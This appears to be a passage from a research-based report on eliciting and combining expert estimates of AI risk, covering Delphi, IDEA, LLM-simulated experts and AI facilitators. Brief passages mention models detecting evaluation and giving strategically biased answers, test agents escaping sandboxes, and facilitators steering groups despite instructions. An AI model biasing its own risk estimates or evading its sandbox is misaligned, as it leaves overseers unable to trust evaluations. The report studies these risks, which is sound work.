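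If people have independent evidence, both kinds of average can be far too cautious. The correct rule is then to multiply their odds but count their shared starting point only once. In the hidden profile, this rule gives the correct 36%, while averaging the estimates of the three employees who each knew one worrying fact gives 5.8%. But if all three had heard about the same incident, the rule would count it three times, and 5.8% would be correct. The facilitator can't choose between these figures without knowing what each estimate is based on.

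Tammet and colleagues also cite studies in which forecasts improved when researchers moved the average log odds further from zero, and so further from a probability of 50%. This could be a mistake for a rare harm. Multiplying the log odds in the example by 1.5 would cut the combined estimate from 5.4% to 1.4%. If the employees had all started from 2% and raised their estimates because of what they knew, it would make more sense to move the combined estimate further from 2%, which would raise it to 8.8%.

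### Why small probabilities make the choice of rule matter

If two people estimate 40% and 60%, the mean of their estimates and the geometric mean of their odds both give 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who estimate 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the lower estimate were 0.01%, the mean would be 5.0% and the geometric mean of the odds would give 0.3%, a fifteenfold difference.

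A single employee can therefore greatly lower the geometric mean by giving a tiny estimate. If the director in the earlier example said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would fall only from 6.8% to 6.7% and the median would stay at 7%, but the geometric mean would fall from 5.4% to 2.6%. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other five said. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which tests ways of combining forecasts from language models, uses the convention that one forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero unless another forecast is 100%. A company that uses the geometric mean should probably set a minimum answer, because few people can reliably tell a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a million.

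The mean has the opposite weakness, because a single high answer can raise it a lot. If the junior who said 12% had said 60%, the mean would more than double to 14.8%, while the geometric mean would rise to 7.9% and the median would again stay at 7%. When the students in Zurich estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, the median of their first estimates was 130, but a few very high answers pulled the mean up to 2,644. The problem is less severe for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but it remains when most estimates are near 1%.

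The median limits the influence of extreme answers, which is useful if those answers are careless or strategic, but a disadvantage if the one extreme answer comes from the only person who knows about a failed safeguard. The company should choose its rule for combining estimates before it sees any of them. Otherwise, somebody who wants a lower figure could choose the rule that produces it and justify the choice afterwards.

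### Giving more weight to better forecasters

A company could give more weight to the employees who have been most accurate in the past. In a method that Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts first answer seed questions, giving a range for each answer. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the correct answer about as often as the experts said they would and are narrow enough to be informative.

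The weights can matter as much as the discussion. If the director earned half the total weight and each junior a tenth, the weighted mean of their original estimates would be 4.5%. If the director did badly on the seed questions and got no weight, the mean would be 8%.

Such weights improve the result only if accuracy on the seed questions predicts accuracy on the real one. In the 2017 network experiment, Becker and colleagues found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on different kinds of question, with average correlations of 0.04 for questions about quantities and 0.03 for questions about percentages. The participants were members of the public guessing from pictures, and specialists answering questions in their own field may be more consistent. But a specialist who is good at predicting how a model will score on a test may have no special skill at predicting whether it will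 cause $100 million of damage.

When a harm is rare, it is nearly impossible to score people's estimates by whether the harm occurs. Suppose one employee puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%. A year without the harm has a probability of 99% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so it is only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate. Favouring the lower estimate by 20 to 1 would take 32 such years in a row, or 32 comparable and independent models over one year. Separating 0.1% from 1% to the same standard would take about 330 years.

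The company may also act on the estimates, which makes them harder to score. If it delays the release and repairs the monitor because the employees said 10%, and no harm follows, the estimate will look too high even if it was right when they made it. Lorenz and colleagues point out a similar problem with climate change forecasts, since a pessimistic one can lead governments to change their policies.

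Employees could instead predict more frequent events, such as how many test agents will escape their sandbox next month. Within a year or so, the results might reveal that somebody is badly overconfident, but they would be much weaker evidence of who is right about a harm that has never happened. Until a company has better evidence of its employees' accuracy, weighting their estimates equally is easier to defend than weighting them by seniority or confidence.

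## Structured methods for eliciting AI risk estimates from experts

The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol both record what each expert thinks before anyone else can influence it, then collect a second answer once the experts have learned what the others think. They learn this in writing through a facilitator in Delphi, and by talking to each other in IDEA.

### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a typical study, in which experts receive the same briefing material and each privately gives an estimate with written reasons. If the twelve employees did this, nobody would have to wait for a turn, so there would be no production blocking. The director's estimate couldn't influence the others, because they wouldn't have seen it. The facilitator could also see who had given no reasons,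 which would discourage loafing.

The facilitator then removes the names and sends everyone a summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree, and why some gave unusually high or low figures. Removing the names reduces evaluation apprehension and the influence of seniority. The engineer can report the monitoring failure anonymously, although the details might still identify them. Circulating reasons as well as numbers helps with hidden profiles, because everyone receives facts that only one person knew. The students in Zurich saw only one another's answers, so they could not learn such facts.

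Next, the experts revise their estimates privately, so they can change their minds without admitting it in front of colleagues. The facilitator may repeat the cycle until the answers stop changing much, but this stopping rule is risky, since answers can converge merely because people have seen one another's numbers.

Delphi's main weakness is that the experts can't question one another directly. If the engineer writes that a monitor was off in March, a colleague who wants to know which test agents were running at the time has to wait for the next round and hope the facilitator passes the question on. If the summary leaves out the monitor, nobody else learns about it.

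Delphi can also be expensive, and it is too slow for a company that plans to release a model next month. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Several hundred experts spent several years estimating hundreds of quantities for a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear power plants.

### The IDEA protocol

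IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes it as a modified Delphi that researchers have used in fields such as environmental risk assessment and political science.

In the first step, each expert studies the evidence alone and answers the four-part question that Jiang and colleagues suggest for doctors: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two extremes. The extremes come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they add a range. This order makes them think about why the risk might be very low, and then why it might be high, before they settle on a number. The fourth part lets people choose a range that feels natural and then say how much they trust it. The usual alternative is to ask everyone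 for a range they are 90% sure of, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

The facilitator can then convert everyone's range to the same level of confidence. If an expert gives a lowest value l, a highest value h, a best guess b and a confidence c, the range at a standard confidence s runs from

b − (b − l) × s/c to b + (h − b) × s/c.

In the earlier example, the director gave a lowest estimate of 0.5%, a highest of 6% and a best guess of 2%, and was 80% confident in the range. Suppose the engineer answers 5%, 30% and 15%, but is only 60% confident. Converted to 80% confidence, the engineer's range widens to between 1.7% and 35%, while the director's stays the same. The two ranges now overlap between 1.7% and 6%, instead of only between 5% and 6%, so the director and engineer disagree less than it first seemed. The conversion is rough because it assumes that a range widens in proportion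 to confidence, and it can produce a lower limit below zero.

Such a range is useful even for a one-off event, when nobody can check it. It shows whether the director's 2% is a firm view or closer to a guess, and colleagues can ask what would have to be true for the risk to be as high as 6%.

In the second step, the facilitator shows the group everyone's first answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ. The first speaker can't influence these answers because they are already on record. The facilitator can ask what might justify the highest figure without making anyone admit they gave it. Unlike in Delphi, the experts can also question one another. But talking brings back production blocking and gives senior and confident people a chance to dominate. An engineer who defends a 15% estimate aloud also gives up most of the protection of anonymity.

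The private second estimate partly makes up for this. Somebody who went quiet when the director objected can still write 15%. It doesn't protect people whom the director has persuaded of something false, but comparing the two sets of estimates shows who changed their estimate, by how much and in which direction. Finally, the second estimates are combined using a rule agreed in advance.

IDEA doesn't require the experts to agree. If it did, the others would pressure the last holdout, who might be the only one who knows about the monitoring failure. An agreed figure of 3% would also hide whether everyone thought 3% or half the group thought 1% and the other half 5%, which the company's board would want to know.

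In experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, groups of four that agreed on an answer had smaller errors than the averages of their members' estimates from before the discussion. This seems to count against IDEA's use of averages, but IDEA averages the estimates people give after discussion, which should also benefit from what they learned. The participants in the experiments were also strangers, so nobody had a boss in the group to give way to.

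### Estimating how much AI helps cybercriminals

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used IDEA in two studies in 2025. In one of them, cybersecurity experts estimated an attacker's chance of developing malware with help from an AI model, given that the chance without AI was 25%. The researchers illustrated the model's ability by describing the hardest hacking exercise it could solve. They used five exercises of increasing difficulty.

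Two separate panels answered these questions. Both thought more capable models would help attackers more, but their average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points, according to Lorenz and Fritz. A structured procedure can therefore give quite different answers depending on who takes part. An AI company that repeated its meeting with twelve other employees might get a noticeably different figure.

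In the other study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion of the most contentious points in between. They considered one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The risk model covered the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage.

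Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate needed a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a reason, so each expert had to give 150 numbers in the first round.

This much work creates conditions for social loafing that were missing when schoolboys only had to call out ideas. By the thirtieth estimate, a tired expert can add a few points for each level of AI capability, and the answers will still look orderly. The experts' reasons averaged 234 characters, or roughly 40 words. Fifty of those add up to a substantial 2,000 words or so, but 40 words is only enough to state a reason briefly. A company would probably learn more by asking its staff five questions and expecting a full explanation of each answer.

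The experts varied greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when considering more capable AI. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, but argue that publishing them helps experts see exactly where they disagree.

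Between the two rounds, the spread of the experts' estimates fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55 on the measure that Lorenz and Fritz use. The experts moved towards the panel's average but seldom mentioned it in their written reasons. Some may have moved because of what they heard in the discussion, but a company still can't rely on written reasons to identify who is deferring to the group.

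### Large panels with and without feedback

Delphi can include far more people than a meeting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered online from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but experts judged the severity only of those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). In later rounds, they could see others' answers and reasons and change their own answers.

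The experts did this for two scenarios. One assumed that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and the other that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The average probabilities of catastrophe for four of the most severe risks were:

| | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
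| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10%. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because the risks are probably related and the experts never estimated them jointly. The same problem would arise if an AI company asked about each route to a harm separately and then added up the answers.

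Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The dropout matters if those who left had different views, for instance because they found the exercise unconvincing. To save people time, the researchers filled in later forms with each person's earlier answers, so doing nothing looks the same as reconsidering an estimate and keeping it. Unchanged answers are therefore weak evidence of conviction.

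Saeri and colleagues also point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Only nine participants, or 4% of those who named their type of employer, worked for a frontier AI company, so the results provide little evidence of what staff at such companies know.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that surveys 339 experts each month without any exchange between them. When the panel began, 76 of the experts (22%) worked in industry, including 20 (6%) at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

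The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly.

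The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of a 50-death or $100 billion event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave almost as high a chance to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi figures are means and the LEAP figures are medians, which a few very high answers affect much less. The Delphi panel also counted damage to democracy and human rights. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show whether seeing other people's answers raised or lowered the estimates.

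In LEAP's first three surveys, experts from industry, universities and policy organisations gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Working in industry apparently doesn't make people much more optimistic or pessimistic about AI progress in general. But the reason for asking a developer's staff is their private knowledge of a particular model, and those questions didn't depend on such knowledge.

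Unlike a single meeting, a repeated survey such as LEAP can show its organisers over time who forecasts well, because many of its questions will have answers that anyone can check. The disadvantage is that a misunderstanding can go unnoticed. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this happened with a question about how fast AI will progress. The survey asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe progress as rapid, but a report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, even if they are just as certain that progress won't be rapid. In an IDEA discussion, participants could have asked what the question meant.

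### Replacing the experts with language models

Experts are expensive and hard to find, so some researchers have tried simulating them. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gave an estimate with reasons, another AI agent summarised the answers without attributing them, and the simulated experts then revised their estimates.

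Since nobody knows the true size of most risks, the researchers first tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They used three sets of hacking tests on which other researchers had measured AI agents' success rates. They hid one result, gave the simulated experts the rest and asked them to estimate the hidden one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

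The simulated experts apparently did well because they recognised the AI models behind the agents and knew roughly how capable those models were. The correlations within each type of task were 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92 when the experts saw the names of the agents and the tests, but fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40 when the researchers hid them. Most of the difference came from the agents' names. The test had only one round and no feedback, so it doesn't show that the Delphi procedure works with simulated experts. It also doesn't show that a model knows what a company's staff know.

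An unreleased model has no public reputation for a simulated expert to recognise. A newer, more capable simulated expert would have the same problem, because it would also lack information about the model.

The company could give a simulated panel its incident records. Such panels respond to new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of sea-level rise and added more recent measurements, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. But the records would leave out whatever staff had not written down, such as an engineer's suspicion that a test was too easy, or anything they were reluctant to put in writing.

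Simulated experts also vary less than their different personas suggest. In the ransomware study, five personas based on the same model initially differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points, and by 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. Twelve personas would be closer to one expert answering twelve times than to twelve employees, so their errors would be highly correlated and averaging their estimates would remove little of the error.

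The comparison with human experts is mixed. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. For ransomware, the simulated experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* came close to the humans on probabilities but predicted a lower total risk, and the gap grew with the AI's capability. They were also less uncertain than the humans. A company that relied on them could underestimate both the risk and its uncertainty.

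*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports objections to simulated experts from a workshop with 22 human experts. Simulated experts can give consistent and plausible estimates, but nobody has shown that those estimates are accurate for AI risks. Their answers reflect their training data, including its biases. Policymakers may also distrust them even if they forecast well, because human experts have a legitimacy that software lacks.

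The most serious objection for an AI developer is that the system estimating the risk is built in much the same way as the system that poses it. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may detect when they are being evaluated and give strategically biased answers. If the company asked its new model, or a close relative of it, how likely the new model is to break into other computers, a reassuring answer would be very weak evidence. Using another company's model would reduce this problem, but might mean sending confidential incident records to a competitor.

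The workshop's participants were still keen to find out whether simulated experts could work, because few people understand both AI and the field where it might cause harm. Jackson and colleagues recommend developing methods that combine automated estimates with human oversight. An AI developer has less need for simulated experts because it already employs people who know the model well.

### What a language model could do for the facilitator

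Jackson and colleagues note that expert elicitation typically needs an experienced facilitator. Much of the facilitator's work is reading, writing and asking questions, and a language model could do some of it even if it shouldn't replace the experts.

A company could test its questions on a panel of simulated experts before employees see them, ignoring the panel's estimates and looking for questions that it misreads. When Lorenz and Fritz ran the ransomware study with simulated experts, the briefing included the share of victims who pay (30%) and the typical payment ($550,000). The question was about the size of a payment when a victim does pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the experts' reasoning, and rewording the question largely fixed it.

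While the employees are giving their first estimates, the model could ask them to supply missing reasons and clarify vague ones. If the engineer mentions the monitoring failure, it could ask which agents were running at the time. Unlike a human facilitator, it could question twelve people privately at once, so nobody would have to wait. This questioning would remove one of Delphi's main weaknesses. It would also make loafing harder, if people answered the questions properly and didn't have another AI write their replies.

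An AI facilitator could also make the experts' reasons more anonymous by removing job titles and distinctive phrases. Rewording might change a reason's meaning, so its author should approve the new version before anyone else sees it.

Summarising is the most obvious job for a language model. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise their experts' comments, checked the results themselves, and gave the experts the original comments along with the summaries. Sharing the originals is a good safeguard against steering, because readers can notice when a summary has left something out. A group of twelve may not need a summary. If each employee writes 40 words, everyone can read all the reasons in about two minutes. With 163 experts, comments of that length would total about 6,500 words for a single risk.

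IDEA's discussion stage is harder to hand over to an AI. While people are talking, the facilitator has to notice when two of them have understood the question differently, ask for the reasons behind an unpopular estimate, and stop the director from taking over. A few lines of ordinary code can convert the ranges and combine the final estimates in a way that anyone can check, so those steps don't need a language model.

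People should still decide what counts as the harm, how to combine the estimates and who may see the names, since each of these choices can change the result. The AI shouldn't offer its own probability before the employees have given their second estimates, because they might defer to it.

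## Experiments with AI facilitators in small groups

A language model can write a summary in seconds, but a facilitator also has to judge when a summary would help and when it would interrupt. Researchers have tested AI facilitators in live text chats with hundreds of small groups. The facilitators got people to share more facts, but they improved decisions in only one of the two large experiments in which the task had a right answer.

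### When the facilitator intervenes

Córdova and colleagues use GPT-5 to score possible interventions and to write them. Every ten seconds, their software checks the chat for new messages. If it finds one, the model reads the conversation and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. If the highest score is above 70, the software prompts the model again to write that message in fewer than 75 words. If somebody posts in the meantime, the software discards the result and starts again, so the group doesn't receive an outdated message.

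The three interventions are:

- A summary lists the facts that people have mentioned. Its score rises when people discuss several things at once, repeat themselves, or ask what they have covered.
- A nudge invites a quiet member to contribute. Its score rises when somebody hasn't posted in the last eight to ten messages, or has spoken only in general terms.
- A devil's-advocate message argues for an alternative to the group's favourite. Its score rises when everybody agrees quickly and nobody objects.

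Suppose the research director says 1%, three colleagues agree within a minute, and the engineer has posted nothing. The model might score a summary 30, a nudge 75 and a devil's-advocate message 85. It would then post the last, perhaps "What would have to go wrong for the risk to be 10%?" It would score another devil's-advocate message lower because it had just posted one, so a nudge to the engineer might follow a few messages later.

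These scores are only the model's estimates. The prompt defines 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one. The researchers checked the threshold on pilot conversations, but they think a more carefully validated rule might work better.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a simpler approach, in which a discussion platform nudges anyone who has been silent for a set time, typically three minutes. The platform skips some nudges at random so that its operators can compare what people do with and without them. A company that held regular risk meetings could do the same to find out whether nudges work on its own staff.

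One feature of Córdova and colleagues' system would be hard to copy in a risk meeting. The prompt for the shared facilitator listed the topics on which each member had private information, though not the information itself, so the facilitator knew whom to ask about each topic. In a risk meeting, nobody knows beforehand that the engineer is the person to ask about gaps in monitoring. The facilitator could instead use notes that employees write before the meeting.

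### Sharing facts and using them

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose which of three fictional cities should host a large sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which each member's own facts favoured one city, Myloria, but the full set of thirty facts favoured another, Eldoron.

The researchers randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Seventy groups had no help, and 71 saw a single message asking them to share everything they knew. An extra participant facilitated each of another 70 groups. GPT-4o facilitated the last 70, posting every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

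Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with AI, compared with 39% of the groups with no help, while the most active members contributed about as much in both. The AI addressed particular members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, which may explain why quiet members contributed more with the AI.

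AI did not improve the groups' decisions. Only 23% of the groups with AI chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those with no help, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Missing facts were only part of the problem. If the groups had counted the pros and cons they mentioned for each city, 63% of those with AI and 60% of those with no help would have chosen Eldoron. Facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the groups' choices than facts about the other cities, perhaps because people kept judging everything by the option they had started with.

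Córdova and colleagues got a better result. They put 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With a facilitator whose messages everybody saw, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the same number did when each member had a private facilitator. The facilitators didn't know which candidate was best. Facilitation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 2.7, but with so few groups, the data are compatible with anything from 1.2 to 6.3.

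Several differences between the experiments could explain why decisions improved in only one of them. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, all five members of each group started with reasons to prefer the same wrong city. In the hiring task, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one of the three already had reason to prefer the right candidate, and the group had a disagreement to resolve.

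Córdova and colleagues also gave participants a simple rule for the hiring task, that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Their facilitator's summaries counted these ratings for each candidate, so once members had shared enough of them, a summary nearly revealed the answer. In the other experiment, GPT-4o also kept track of pros and cons, but people still had to decide how much a city's humidity mattered.

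The facilitators differed too. GPT-4o posted on a fixed schedule and had instructions to hear from everyone and keep score. GPT-5 posted only when its scores were high enough, and it also challenged early agreement.

Finally, the researchers measured success differently. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so a facilitator could raise the score by helping a group agree. Alsobay and colleagues treated the majority's answer as the group's decision, and in 254 of their 281 groups everybody reported the same answer, so more agreement could hardly have raised the score.

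As in both tasks, the people in a risk meeting know different things, but they have no rule like counting the exceptional ratings. A summary can include the facts that a monitor was off for two weeks and that a test agent made odd connections, but it can't show whether an estimate of 2% should become 6% or 36%. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help with a problem that has no correct answer. The evidence that a facilitator would bring out more of what the employees know is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would improve their estimate.

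Alsobay and colleagues suggest helping people use the facts by alternating between sharing information and reflecting on it, or by borrowing procedures such as Delphi. In the employees' meeting, the facilitator could stop after somebody mentions the monitoring failure and ask everyone to write down how it changes their estimate and why, although neither experiment tested this.

### Private and public messages

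Private and public facilitation led to the same number of correct decisions in the hiring task, but apparently in different ways. When everybody saw the facilitator's messages, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. With private facilitators they revealed 1.9, not a statistically significant increase. But the rate at which these groups repeated facts that everybody already had was only about half as high, after the researchers adjusted for how much each group discussed.

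Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions about its usefulness, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Some people with a private facilitator disliked that each member received different messages.

However, strangers choosing a fictional professor have little to fear from a public message. If a facilitator tells the whole meeting that it hasn't heard from the engineer, eleven colleagues will be waiting for the answer. Even among the strangers in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, one participant felt pressured and singled out by such a message, though another said it was a useful reminder to share more. A private nudge puts less pressure on a frightened employee, but someone who hasn't prepared can ignore it more easily.

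Private messages are harder to check. Twelve employees could each receive a different argument about the same safeguard, and none could tell whether the facilitator was pushing one colleague harder than another. It is probably sensible to keep summaries public and nudges private, and to let an administrator read everything afterwards. Córdova and colleagues didn't test this mixture, because each of their conditions used only private or only public messages.

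### Taking part and feeling included

The better decisions in the hiring task didn't come from more equal participation. The Gini coefficient for the number of words each member wrote was about 0.19 with or without a facilitator. That is roughly equivalent to the members of a three-person group writing 48%, 33% and 19% of the words, so there wasn't much inequality to remove.

A group can share more information without its members contributing more equally, because word counts don't measure what people say. If an engineer writes only 30 of a group's 300 words but uses them to report a monitoring failure that the others didn't know about, everyone else may need to change their estimate. A facilitator could double the engineer's share by asking for comments on facts that everybody already knows, but the others would learn nothing from those comments.

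Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, compared how equally people took part with what they thought of the facilitator. In two experiments with 879 participants, groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide a donation among three charities. Each member privately chose a division before and after each discussion, and these choices helped decide how $7,200 of real money was split. There was no right answer, and everyone had the same information.

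One experiment, with 68 groups, compared three AI models that had only brief instructions. The other, with 225 groups, compared discussions without a facilitator to discussions facilitated by one of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summarising version recapped people's views, while the problem-spotting version looked for specific faults, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and tried to correct them.

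Neither version significantly increased agreement. On the researchers' 100-point scale, agreement rose during the discussion by 29 points without a facilitator, 32 with the summarising version and 26 with the problem-spotting one. Agreement had little room to increase further, because more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Turn-taking was about as unequal with either version as without a facilitator. The variance in the number of turns each member took was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarising version and 2.1 with the problem-spotting one.

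Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said this was because it included everyone. The researchers counted this reason 90 times among people who preferred the summarising version and 106 times among those who preferred the problem-spotting version. They call this an "illusion of inclusion" because people praised the facilitators for including everyone, but the counts of turns did not show this.

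The name slightly overstates the finding. After every discussion, participants also rated how far they had felt heard and understood, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. So people gave inclusion as a reason for liking the facilitator, but they didn't report feeling more included just after using it. Their comments also may not be mistaken, because when a facilitator repeats somebody's point and asks the others to respond, that person gets some attention, even if they don't speak more often.

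*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) similarly summarises research on live facilitation as finding that people like it but that it rarely improves consensus. In Córdova and colleagues' study, however, facilitators increased both agreement and accuracy, though the results don't show that more equal participation was the reason.

### How facilitators take up room

GPT-4o's messages in the city experiment averaged 79 words, while the human facilitators' averaged nine. GPT-4o posted about seven times per discussion, so each group had about 550 words from the facilitator to read in ten minutes. Participants complained about repetition, interruptions and feeling rushed.

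The imbalance was larger in Parisi and colleagues' comparison of models. In an average five-minute discussion, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words and the three humans together wrote 100. At 240 words a minute, reading the model's messages would take nearly two and a half minutes, or about half the discussion. In groups with Claude 4.5 Haiku, the model wrote 226 words and the humans together wrote 122. Participants preferred the wordier models, so a company that asked staff which facilitator they liked might choose one that leaves them less room to contribute.

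Reading a long message may make people lose ideas, much as waiting for a turn does. People in a text chat can type whenever they like, but an engineer who stops to read 79 words about customers may forget an idea about suppliers. Neither experiment measured this loss. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment with a control group, people took only slightly fewer turns with a facilitator (an average of 14) than without one (15). The loss of ideas could be larger in a spoken meeting. If a facilitator reads out 550 words at 150 words a minute, nobody else can speak for almost four minutes.

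Specific instructions about length help keep an AI facilitator's messages short. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 88 words per message when Parisi and colleagues set no limit. When they asked for one to three sentences, it averaged about 43 words in the summarising version and 31 in the problem-spotting version. Alsobay and colleagues told GPT-4o to be as concise as possible, and it still averaged 79 words.

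### How a neutral facilitator can steer

Parisi and colleagues told the summarising and problem-spotting facilitators not to introduce ideas of their own, but the facilitators still changed where some of the money went. Groups with the problem-spotting facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women, a charity, 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. The analysis was unplanned and covered nine charities, which makes a chance finding more likely, but chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference (p < 0.001).

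They suspect that the facilitators steered groups by repeating people's proposals. When a facilitator restates an unusual proposal in a tidy summary, the proposal becomes easier to remember and may seem more official.

In one transcript from the comparison of models, three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but was happy to change. The facilitator then mentioned giving the orphans 0% in four messages in a row, and in the last three it asked whether members were comfortable with that, until all of them had agreed. The group might have chosen 0% anyway, because everyone preferred the animal charities. The facilitator did ask whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans, but it never gave the original 20% the same attention.

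GPT-5 mini steered another group more directly. Before anyone had proposed a division, it offered three examples "to seed the discussion", and one member replied "option b". Opening a risk meeting by asking whether the answer was more like 1%, 5% or 10% would probably have a similar effect.

With three charities, the average share is a third, so the 5.5-point shift was about a sixth of a typical share. A proportional shift in a risk estimate of 6% would be about one percentage point, not 5.5. This only gives a sense of scale, because nobody has measured how far a facilitator moves estimates of small probabilities.

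Parisi and colleagues could detect the steering because they had hundreds of discussions to compare. A company that holds one meeting can't know what its employees would have said without the facilitator. Collecting their private estimates before the discussion would show how much the estimates changed, but not whether the facilitator caused the change. The company could split its staff into two groups and give each a facilitator based on a different model. A large gap between the groups' estimates would be worth investigating, although two groups of six can easily disagree for other reasons.

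It would be better to limit what the facilitator can do. Ordinary software could display everyone's first estimates, without names and in the same format, so that the facilitator never chooses which number to repeat. The facilitator could then summarise only the reasons, and employees could correct a summary before the discussion moves on. The company should also avoid using the model it is assessing as the facilitator, for the same reason it shouldn't ask that model for an estimate.

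### When agreement is the wrong goal

Facilitators in the hiring task also made groups more likely to agree. For the same total number of messages, facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice than groups without a facilitator, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. Members had an incentive to agree, because each would receive a $1.50 bonus only if all three voted for the best candidate.

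Some of the improvement in decisions may therefore have come from persuading the last member who disagreed. Córdova and colleagues checked how many members of each group had seen enough facts to put the right candidate ahead. Among groups where nobody had, one of the eight without a facilitator unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with six of the eleven with one. Better sharing of facts can't explain those six decisions. These are very few groups, however, and a push towards agreement can't easily explain the whole improvement. If every facilitated group had agreed on one of the three candidates at random, about a third would have been right, but 56.5% were.

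A hiring group has to choose somebody, but a company that wants a probability can combine twelve different estimates without needing agreement. A facilitator that gently brought the engineer down from 15% to 3% would only hide a disagreement that the board ought to know about.

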